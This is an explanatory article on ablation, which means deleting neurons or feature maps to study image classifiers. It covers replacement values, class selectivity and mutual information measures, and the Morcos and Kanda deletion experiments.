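# Deleting neurons to study how image classification networks work

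## Image classifiers, their units and the question deletion answers

Neuron deletion is a method for studying how a trained image classifier works. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list (cat, truck, ski resort). Most are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units that loosely resemble nerve cells and pass numbers to one another. Researchers delete a unit by fixing its output at a value that doesn't depend on the picture, often zero, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They then measure how much worse the network classifies. Most papers call this ablation. Its best-known use is to test an assumption behind a lot of earlier work, that the units whose behaviour people can easily describe also matter most to the result.

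### From pixels to class scores

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a very small network to read handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 picture of a digit. These feed a layer of 20 artificial neurons, or units. That layer feeds a second layer of 10 units, which feeds 10 output units, one per digit. The two middle layers are called "hidden" layers, and researchers usually delete units from these.

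Each hidden unit does the same short sum. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is a fixed number belonging to that one connection, and adds up the results. Then it applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a rule that passes positive totals through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ therefore outputs

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

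where b is a constant, the bias (Meyes and colleagues left it out). The output units skip the ReLU. A formula with the name softmax turns their ten totals into ten positive numbers that sum to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities, and the highest is the network's answer.

The weights start out random. A training program then runs labelled pictures through the network and nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the right class, which is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of pictures for which the right class got the highest score (or, for top-5 accuracy, one of the five highest). A deletion can raise the loss without changing the accuracy, for example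 by lowering the probability of the right digit from 0.9 to 0.6.

Meyes and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 pictures and measured its accuracy on a test set of 10,000 others, of which it classified 94.6% correctly. The test pictures must be separate because a network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures and still fail on new ones.

Image classification networks mostly use filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its outputs form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern fits the weights. The filters in each later layer slide across all the feature maps from the layer before. A network with this design is called a convolutional network. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied one whose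 first layer has 96 filters, each with a 55 by 55 map, and whose fifth layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 by 13 map. Two ordinary layers of 4,096 units each follow.

All 3,025 values in one of those first-layer maps come from the same weights, so they measure one pattern at 3,025 places, and it makes sense to treat the map as a single thing. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a study from the AI laboratory DeepMind, made the deletion method well known. It uses "unit" to mean a single neuron in a simple network and an entire feature map in a convolutional one, so deleting a unit in a convolutional network blanks the whole map.

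### Datasets and designs

Four image datasets are common in these studies. MNIST, which Meyes and colleagues used, contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 object categories. Places is sorted by scene rather than object. It had 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories when Zhou and colleagues trained on it, and a later version has 365 categories. Random guessing is right about 10% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the same accuracy means different things on different datasets.

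The networks also differ in a few components that affect what a deletion does. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values during training to control their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Dropout sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step, so it is a kind of deletion to which the weights can still adjust. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which lets the signal bypass the block. The 50-layer ImageNet network that Morcos and colleagues tested has these connections. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the picture into square patches and mixes information between them in proportions it computes separately for each picture.

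### Cat neurons and object detectors

A natural way to study a trained network is to see which pictures make each unit respond. In June 2012, Dean and Ng announced in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* that a neuron in one of Google's networks had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats, although nobody had given the network a picture labeled "cat".

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on stills from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested how well a simple threshold on each neuron's output could separate cat faces from other pictures. The best neuron was right about 75% of the time, compared with 64.8% for calling every picture a non-cat, so the original cat neuron was a fairly unreliable cat detector. At that stage, the network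 had been trained only to reproduce its input in a compact form, not to classify images, so it had no "cat" answer for the neuron to contribute to.

To study units in real classifiers, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. The workers named the regions' common theme and marked any that didn't fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the theme. Colours and simple elements such as horizontal lines were more common themes in the early layers, while objects and whole scenes were more common in the later ones. Surprisingly, the network trained on Places had more object units than the one trained on ImageNet, even though the Places labels named only scenes.

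Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the human workers with a program that marks where each of 1,825 visual concepts appears in a picture. They measured how much the areas where a unit's output was in its top 1% overlapped with each concept (the area where both occur, divided by the area where either does). In the last convolutional layer of a Places classifier, more than one of the 512 units matched airplanes. Places has no "airplane" class, yet a threshold on the output of one of these units, number 150, could separate ImageNet's photographs of airplanes from those of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

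The practice of studying units one at a time comes from neuroscience. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trace it through a century of recordings from single nerve cells, and borrow the field's term "selectivity" for how much a cell's response varies with what the animal sees. A selective unit responds much more to one class than to the others, while an unselective unit responds about equally to all classes or strongly to several. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The closest real example is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", named after cells in epilepsy patients that responded to photographs of particular celebrities. Jerry Lettvin introduced the phrase "grandmother cell" around 1969 with a joke about a surgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand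 "mother cells" from his brain. Deletion experiments test units the same way, by removing them and observing what changes.

### Why a response is not enough

A unit can affect the network's answer only through the weights on its outgoing connections, and a record of which pictures excite the unit doesn't include those weights. They might be close to zero. The unit might respond to something that tends to appear with cats, such as fur, but mainly affect the score for "rug". Or several units might carry the same information, so that the network would do as well without any one of them. Such redundancy is plausible because Bau and colleagues found more than one unit for "airplane" and for "head".

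A unit's selectivity can make it look more or less important than it is, as a toy network shows. Suppose unit A outputs 1 for cats and trucks and 0 otherwise, and unit B outputs 1 for cats and ships and 0 otherwise. Neither is selective for a single class. But a unit in the next layer that outputs max(0, A + B − 1) gives 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and setting either A or B to zero removes that cat signal. Suppose instead that units C and D both output 1 for cats only, and that the network answers "cat" whenever C + D is above zero. C is perfectly selective for cats, but deleting it changes no answers because D still keeps the sum above zero for every cat.

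Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees is "a spurious correlation" or has "a causal role". Leavitt and Morcos argue more broadly that pictures of what excites a neuron encourage people to assume, without checking, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task and is typical of the network. They want falsifiable hypotheses, and "this unit responds to cats" is a weak one because it doesn't predict what the network would do without the unit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same complaint and finds that methods which intervene on a network address it better, though not fully, because many interventions disturb several behaviours at once and different parts of a network can appear to control the same behaviour.

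### Lesions in brains and in networks

Brain scientists have the same problem, and have long addressed it by studying what happens when a brain region is disrupted. Recording from a region shows that its activity goes along with some behaviour, but *Methods matter* explains that confirming the region contributes requires interfering with it and finding an effect on the behaviour. The most famous human case is the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring new memories. The best evidence of this kind is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but not B, and damage to another area impairs B but not A.

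Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, consider this causal link the main strength of the lesion method. They also list the method's weaknesses in patients: the patient may have had other problems before the damage, lesions don't fall evenly across the brain, and the brain adapts afterwards. Deletion in an artificial network avoids these problems. The same weights process the same test pictures before and after, the experimenter can delete any unit and restore it later, and the network doesn't adapt unless someone restarts the training.

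One difficulty that does carry over is what Genon and colleagues call degeneracy: different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, so there may be no single area that the behaviour needs. They describe how this frustrated the hope of finding the necessary brain area for each task. Units C and D above are an example. Most lesion studies disturb one element at a time, according to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. A researcher who deleted C, restored it and then deleted D would find no damage either time. A harmless deletion therefore shows that the network can do without that unit while all the others are in place, not that the unit does nothing.

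### Pruning and design ablation

Two other practices resemble deletion, and one of them shares its usual name, ablation. The other, pruning, removes weights or units to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, so engineers look for the parts whose removal does the least harm to performance. Meyes and colleagues point out that 4 of the 20 units in their first hidden layer would be good candidates. But pruning often includes further training, in which the remaining weights adjust to make up for the loss. This is sensible engineering, but a test done after retraining shows whether some network could manage without the unit, not whether the original network relied on it. Bau and colleagues therefore set units to zero without retraining.

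Machine learning papers also use "ablation study" to mean removing a component from a network's design and, usually, training a new network from scratch. Le and colleagues did this when they removed a step that evens out local contrast and trained again. The best neuron for detecting human faces was 81.7% accurate in the original network and 78.5% accurate in the new one. This comparison measures how much the step helps, but it can't show what any neuron in the first network was doing, since the second network has different neurons.

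### DeepMind's question

Morcos and Barrett wrote *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* for a general audience and published it on DeepMind's website on 21 March 2018. They contrasted "cat neurons" with what they called confusing neurons, which are active for a seemingly random mix of pictures and make up the majority. People had studied the first kind extensively, but nobody knew how much they mattered relative to the rest. Morcos and Barrett asked how important small groups of neurons are, and then asked, "Are more easily interpretable neurons also more important to the network's computation?"

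The study's first main claim is that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones. Its second is that networks that correctly classify new images withstand neuron deletion better than networks that can only classify their training images.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied to the first claim within months. It holds that highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a unit is supposed to be important for.

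## Choosing what to delete and what to put in its place

In a deletion experiment, the experimenter first runs labelled test pictures through the intact network and records the accuracy. They then set one unit's output to a fixed value, run the same pictures again and subtract the new accuracy from the old. Then they restore the unit and repeat the process with the next. The result depends on how large a part they delete and on what value they put in its place.

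### The loop on a toy network

A new toy network has three units, A, A′ and B, and we test it on three pictures. The cat score is A + A′, the dog score is B, and the car score is always 0.5.

| Picture | A | A′ | B | Cat score | Dog score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

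The right class has the highest score every time, so the baseline is three out of three. Setting A to zero lowers the cat picture's cat score from 1.8 to 0.9, which still beats 0.8. The other two answers don't change either, so the damage in accuracy is zero, although the loss on the cat picture rises from 0.49 to 0.95. Deleting A′ instead has the same effect, because the two are redundant, like units C and D earlier. Deleting only B lowers the dog picture's dog score to 0, so "car" wins with 0.5 and accuracy falls to two out of three.

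In a real network, a unit's output can be overwritten with a few lines of code. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, lets users attach a "forward hook" to a layer. The hook is a short function that runs each time the layer has computed its output and can change that output before the next layer receives it. A convolutional layer's output is a block of numbers indexed by picture, unit, row and column, so the hook writes the replacement value into every row and column of the chosen unit. The weights don't change, so removing the hook restores the network. The experimenter also has to switch off anything that varies between runs, such as dropout, because it could change the accuracy even when nothing is deleted.

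Each deletion requires one pass over the test pictures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* used 200 validation pictures for each of the 365 Places classes, or 73,000 in all. Testing each unit in a 256-unit layer on them takes about 18.7 million picture evaluations. This equals nearly 12 passes through that study's 1.6 million training pictures, though without the extra work of adjusting weights. The layers before the deleted unit produce the same results every time, so the experimenter can avoid some of this work by computing those results once and storing them.

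Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the effect of a deletion by comparing the altered network's output with the intact network's output instead of with the correct labels. A deletion that happens to correct a mistake therefore counts as damage, even though it improves accuracy. Their measure is useful for finding how much the network relied on a part, whether or not that reliance helped it classify images correctly.

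### A weight is not a unit

The smallest part one can delete is a single weight. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) deleted individual weights in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* to test an assumption behind much pruning, that the largest weights matter most. Their paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. They trained three convolutional networks, from the small LeNet-5 to the 50-layer ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.

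In one experiment, researchers set each weight to zero in turn, measured the accuracy, and then restored the weight. They ranked the weights by absolute size and again by the accuracy lost. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, compared with about 10% for two unrelated rankings. So a large weight is more likely than a small one to affect accuracy, but picking weights by size misses roughly three quarters of those that affect it most.

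Noise alone could produce much of that low overlap. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 pictures, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values. ResNet-18, the middle-sized network, has around 11 million weights, so vast numbers of them must tie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and they consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet-5. They give no estimates of how much the results vary between runs.

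Changing many weights at once had much clearer effects. Adding the same small amount to the largest 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Dividing the weights by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points for the largest 10% and 3 points for a random 10%, but division changes large weights more than small ones, so addition is the fairer test.

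In a third experiment, they permanently zeroed the largest 10% and retrained the rest of the network. After 20 passes over the training data, both ResNets still had about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. When they divided the top 10% into smaller bands, retraining couldn't repair the damage from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, but the networks recovered almost fully from losing the others.

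We can infer little about units from these results on weights, as Chen and colleagues point out. A 3 by 3 filter applied to 256 feature maps has 2,304 weights. Zeroing one leaves 2,303, so the unit usually responds to pictures in almost the same way and still passes its output to the whole next layer. Deleting the unit removes that output everywhere. We also can't add up the damage from zeroing each weight to get the damage from deleting the unit, because in each single-weight test the other 2,303 weights were still there to preserve the unit's response. Chen and colleagues ask whether a weight's size predicts its importance, while Morcos and colleagues ask whether the selectivity of a unit's response predicts the unit's importance, and a unit with small weights can be highly selective.

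At the other extreme, one can delete a whole layer. This is pointless in a network without residual connections, because no information about the picture gets past the layer and the network gives every picture the same answer. With residual connections, the experimenter can delete what a block of layers adds and still let the block's input through. Researchers who study individual units usually delete one whole feature map at a time, which is between these extremes.

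### Four replacement values

A deleted unit still has to output something, because the next layer's sums include it. Researchers mostly use one of four values:

- zero;
- the unit's mean output over a set of pictures;
- its output on another picture, which they draw at random ("resampling");
- the constant that does the least harm, which they find by a search ("optimal ablation").

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that in an ordinary layer, holding a unit's output at a constant c is the same as removing the unit and correcting the biases in the next layer. If the unit feeds into another unit through a weight w, the correction adds w × c to the other unit's bias. Setting c to zero leaves the biases as they were, while setting it to the unit's mean output shifts each bias by the deleted unit's average contribution.

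In the toy network, the replacement value determines which picture is misclassified. The mean of B is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. If B always outputs 0.6, the network still classifies the dog picture correctly, because 0.6 is higher than the car score of 0.5. But the car score is also 0.5 on the car picture, so the network labels the car a dog. Accuracy is two out of three with either value, but the network misclassifies the dog when B is set to zero and the car when B is set to its mean. The two values would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which class B helps the network recognize.

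Replacing B's output with any constant does some damage. A and A′ each have the same output for the dog picture as for the car picture, so B is the only unit whose output differs between them. With B held constant, both pictures get the same three scores and therefore the same answer.

Replacing unit A's output can cause a different problem. Setting it to zero or to its mean, about 0.37, changes no decisions. But suppose the experimenter uses A's output on another picture, and that picture happens to be the cat for both the dog and the car. A's output is then 0.9, the cat score rises to 1.0, and the network classifies both pictures as cats. These errors come from the false cat signal rather than a loss of needed information, which A′ still carries.

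Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the picture, while spoofing inserts information that is wrong, or that contradicts the rest of the network so badly that later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training. A measure of how much a part contributes should count only the deletion effect.

Their solution is to ask how well the network could have done without the part. They hold everything else fixed and search for the constant a that minimises the average loss

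E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where X is a random input, M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X, a) is its output with the part held at a, and L measures the difference between the two. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. The proof is short. A randomly drawn replacement does, on average, the average of the damage done by the constants it might turn out to be, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from zero, the mean or resampling must therefore be spoofing, since the best constant gives the network no more information about the input than they do.

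That extra damage made up most of the total in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, using the best constant did 11% as much damage as using zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as using the mean. These components were much larger than single units, and the ratios could be quite different in an image classifier.

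The best constant also has drawbacks. There's no formula for it, so finding it takes extra computation for every component. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. The best constant depends on the test pictures too. For B, it's any value above 0.5 if the pictures are all dogs, and any value below 0.5 if they're all cars. In either case the measured damage would be zero, even though B is essential for telling dogs from cars. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value of a part might carry at least weak information.

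### Why the mean can do more harm than zero

Morcos and colleagues deleted more and more feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell significantly faster when they replaced the activations with their mean than with zero. This may be surprising, since the mean keeps a unit's average contribution. They used zero in all their other experiments.

Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. They trained networks of ordinary layers, without filters, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (clothing pictures in MNIST's format), and averaged results over at least 35 networks per setting. In a few cases the mean did slightly less damage than zero. The result varied with the activation function (the rule, such as ReLU, that turns a unit's total into its output), the training method and the order of deletion. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, zero was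 better, by a wide margin in the second hidden layer. With a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, the mean was sometimes better in the first layer, and zero was usually better in the second.

Both results make sense if units differ in how often they output 0. A ReLU unit that outputs 1 for one picture in ten and 0 for the other nine has a mean of 0.1. Replacing its output with zero changes it for only one picture, while using the mean changes it for all ten. Another unit might average 5 and always output between 4 and 6. Training would then have fitted the next layer's biases to an input of around 5. Using the mean changes this unit's output by at most 1, while using zero changes it by at least 4. Zero should therefore do less harm in a layer where most units usually output 0, and the mean should do less harm in a layer where units are always active.

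Two details of the experiments may also explain why setting activations to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean. Morcos and colleagues computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map. This produces a smooth, faint map, whereas the map for a real photograph may have a few strong peaks on an empty background. And in networks trained with dropout, the weights have already adjusted to some activations being zero. These explanations fit the results but are guesses.

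The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) deleted a random half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer, which are in the layers that mix information between patches. The network's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures fell from 80.3% to 48.7% when they replaced each neuron's output with either zero or its mean, and to 47.7% when they used its most common value. Those differences are well within the variation between random selections. Accuracy was somewhat worse, at 39.3%, when they used the neurons' outputs for pictures of random pixels. Pochinkov and colleagues observe that most such neurons have outputs spread evenly on both sides of zero, so zero and the mean are nearly the same number. A ReLU unit's mean, by contrast, is above zero unless its output is always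 zero.

The same reasoning explains why the choice of replacement value hardly matters for single weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced deleted weights in a language model with the average of their whole weight matrix and got almost the same result as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights.

Recent work on other kinds of networks hasn't produced a standard choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main language model experiments using the mean. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies networks that score language models' answers, prefers zero because the mean gave more variable results. More stable results don't show that zero is less misleading, since it could do the same irrelevant harm every time.

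### Register tokens in DINO

Replacing a part's output with zero can be very misleading when that output is never normally near zero. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found an example in DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision transformers that learn from pictures without labels. These networks keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the picture, and one more token that summarises the whole picture. Some versions also have four "register" tokens, which belong to no patch and which the network can use to store information about the whole picture. Deleting a register overwrites a whole list of numbers, 384 of them in the smaller networks, rather than a single neuron's output.

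Parodi and colleagues left the networks' weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on their output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then used forward hooks to overwrite all four registers after every block of layers. They tried zero, the average register values, random noise with the same mean and spread, and the registers from other pictures. The accuracies for the smaller networks were:

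| What the registers contained | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own values | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Averages | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Another picture's values | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Setting the registers to zero lowered performance by 18.9 points in one network and 36.6 in the other, but filling them with any plausible contents worked as well as the right ones. The classifier therefore depended on the registers having normal values, rather than on what they contained about the particular picture. Zeros are far from anything a register usually holds, and the disturbance grew from layer to layer as the other tokens drew on the registers. Zeroing alone would have wrongly suggested that the registers hold information the network badly needs.

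Two checks support this reading. Zeroing four random patch tokens in the same networks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so zeros aren't equally harmful everywhere. Replacing the summary token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, so this replacement can detect when a network depends on a token's contents.

Parodi and colleagues studied only networks whose weights stay fixed, and they leave open whether the registers' contents matter when someone trains the network further for a new task. Zeroing does not always exaggerate a unit's importance, because many ReLU units output zero for most pictures anyway. A unit that almost never outputs zero is more like a register. It therefore helps to check a unit's usual outputs before choosing a replacement value, and to repeat the experiment with a second value. Parodi and colleagues recommend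 that anyone who uses zeros also try either the average or another picture's values. A further check is a size-matched null, which is a disturbance as large as the deletion but unrelated to what the unit computed.

### Zeroing a filter before batch normalisation

An experimenter who intends to replace a unit's output with zero can accidentally replace it with a different value. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes deletion as setting a unit's weights and bias to zero. In a plain network, this has the same effect as overwriting the output with zero, because the weighted sum is zero for every picture and the ReLU leaves it at zero.

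Many networks have batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU, however. During testing, it turns the filter's total z into

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and spread of z that the network stored during training, and γ and β are two constants that it learned. Setting the filter's weights to zero makes z zero but leaves these four numbers alone. The unit's output becomes max(0, β − γμ/σ), which is often not zero.

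Suppose that μ is −1, σ is 0.5, γ is 1 and β is 0. A typical total of −1 becomes 0 after normalisation, so the unit outputs 0. Setting the weights to zero makes z equal 0 and the normalised value (0 + 1)/0.5 = 2, which the ReLU passes on. The attempted deletion therefore makes the unit output 2 at every position in every picture. If the totals follow a bell curve, the intact unit reaches 2 at only about 2% of positions. If μ were +1 instead, the normalised value would be −2 and the ReLU would turn it into zero, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

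In either case, the unit's output no longer depends on the picture, so this is still a deletion. But the replacement value depends on the stored numbers and differs from unit to unit, so some units could appear important only because the procedure left them at a high value. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* includes networks with batch normalisation in its comparison, and for these its method gives zero only if it also sets γ and β to zero. Morcos and colleagues fixed the units' activity directly and left the weights unchanged, which avoids the problem as long as the activity is overwritten after the normalisation.

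## Comparing selective with unselective units

Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit in three networks was and how much damage deleting it did. They concluded that selective units are no more important than the rest. A later experiment on two other networks supports this conclusion, but critics have found serious faults in the measure of selectivity.

### The class selectivity index

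Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure from one that neuroscientists use for nerve cells. They ran the test pictures through the intact network and worked out each unit's average output for each class. For a feature map, they first averaged over every position in the map. The class selectivity index is then

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the highest of the class averages and r is the mean of the averages for all the other classes. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit with the same average for every class gets 0, and a unit that responds to only one class gets 1.

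In the toy network with units A, A′ and B, unit A outputs 0.9 for the cat picture and 0.1 for the dog and the car. Its index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.80, and so is the index of A′. Unit B outputs 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 for the three pictures, so m is 0.8, r is 0.5 and the index is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. B is much less selective than A, but it is the only unit whose deletion makes the network misclassify a picture.

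Index values are easier to interpret as ratios. If the index is s, the unit's average output for its top class is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times its average for the other classes. An index of 0.23 means 1.6 times as much, 0.5 means three times, 0.8 means nine times and 0.9 means 19 times.

The ratio doesn't measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit that outputs 0.009 for cats and 0.001 for everything else gets the same 0.80 as unit A. A dead unit, which outputs zero for every picture, would give 0/0, so Morcos and colleagues assign it an index of 0. Units with low scores can therefore include dead units as well as units that respond to everything.

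### Mutual information

As Morcos and colleagues point out, a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They therefore repeated their experiments with a second measure, mutual information, which is how much a unit's output reduces one's uncertainty about the class:

I = H(class) − H(class | output)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all classes. Its unit is the bit. In the second term, H is the average uncertainty that remains once the output is known. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Three made-up units show how far the two measures can differ:

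| The unit's output | Class selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for cats, 0 for the other nine classes | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 for five classes, 0 for the other five | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |
| 1 for the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 bits |

The last unit identifies the class of every picture, but it has the lowest index.

Class selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions in real networks. In networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, feature maps had a substantially lower class selectivity index but higher mutual information with batch normalisation than without it.

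Mutual information doesn't account for redundancy, however. In the toy network, A's output separates the cat from the other two pictures and B's output separates the car from the other two, so each provides 0.92 bits, even though A has a duplicate and B doesn't.

### The 2018 experiment

The smallest of the three networks classified MNIST digits and had two hidden layers of 128 units each. The second, for CIFAR-10, was an 11-layer convolutional network with 64 to 512 feature maps per layer, 2,816 in all. The third, for ImageNet, was a 50-layer residual network. Morcos and colleagues deleted one unit at a time and compared the change in test loss with the unit's class selectivity index.

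They summarised the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the ranking of units by selectivity agrees with their ranking by damage. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Because it uses only the order, a few units whose deletion causes very large damage can't dominate the result.

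For the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was 0.095. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the damage ranking that the selectivity ranking accounts for, which is less than 1%. Many highly selective units caused hardly any damage when deleted. For the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective feature maps tended to cause less damage, and selectivity accounted for about 18% of the variation. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective feature maps was no more harmful than deleting unselective ones.

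Morcos and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each layer. The vast majority of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Separating the layers is important because deletions did more damage in early layers, where selectivity was also lower, so pooling all the layers can produce a negative correlation by itself.

Mutual information, used in place of the index, was also generally a poor predictor of damage. The results were a little less consistent, with some sign of a relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

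The last check used the L1 norm of a filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Engineers who prune networks had found that removing filters with a small norm usually does little harm. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage well, selective feature maps should tend to have filters with a large norm. They found no correlation between selectivity and norm in the ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

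This check adds little to the direct measurements. Two quantities can each have a correlation of 0.6 with damage and no correlation with each other, because they may reflect different causes of the damage. Also, batch normalisation after a filter cancels any overall scaling of its weights, so doubling every weight would double the norm without changing the unit's output.

### What the low correlations imply

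The experiment supports only the conclusion that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much the overall loss rises when that unit alone is deleted. Researchers who study the most selective units therefore can't assume that the network relies on those units most. Some units do matter more than others, and Morcos and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out predicting which ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods used to study both kinds of network, raises the question: "If selectivity is not predictive of unit importance, what is?"

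Selective units may still be useful. Deleting A and A′ together makes the toy network classify the cat as a dog. The overall loss can also hide damage to a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a deletion that raises the loss on one class by 1 and doesn't change the others raises the average loss by only 0.001.

An unselective unit is not necessarily important. Deleting a single unit usually has little effect on accuracy, whether or not the unit is selective. Because most of these effects are close to zero, the ranking of units by lost accuracy depends partly on which pictures are in the test set, and this pushes any correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy towards zero.

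Morcos and colleagues also suggest that highly selective units may harm performance. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network is weak evidence for this, since it would also appear if deleting any unit hurt performance but deleting selective units hurt it less. A selective unit whose deletion lowers the loss would be better evidence.

### Deletions that improve the network

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found such units in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19, two well-known ImageNet networks, and focused on two fully connected layers near the end of each, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. They deleted each unit in turn and recorded the percentage change in the loss.

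Most deletions slightly increased the loss. The median increase was 0.053% in AlexNet's fc6 and 0.064% in its fc7, and about half as much in VGG-19. But some deletions lowered the loss. Removing one fc6 unit with a selectivity index of 0.96 lowered AlexNet's loss by 0.051%, while removing a unit with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%.

Kanda and colleagues also measured the sparseness of each unit, which doesn't involve classes. If a unit's responses to N pictures are r₁ to r_N, its sparseness is

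(1 − (Σr)² / (N Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N)

A unit that responds to a single picture gets 1, and a unit that responds equally to every picture gets 0. The rank correlations with damage were:

| Layer | Selectivity index and damage | Sparseness and damage |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Most of the convolutional layers had negative correlations too. The exceptions were the last convolutional layer in each network and one early layer in VGG-19.

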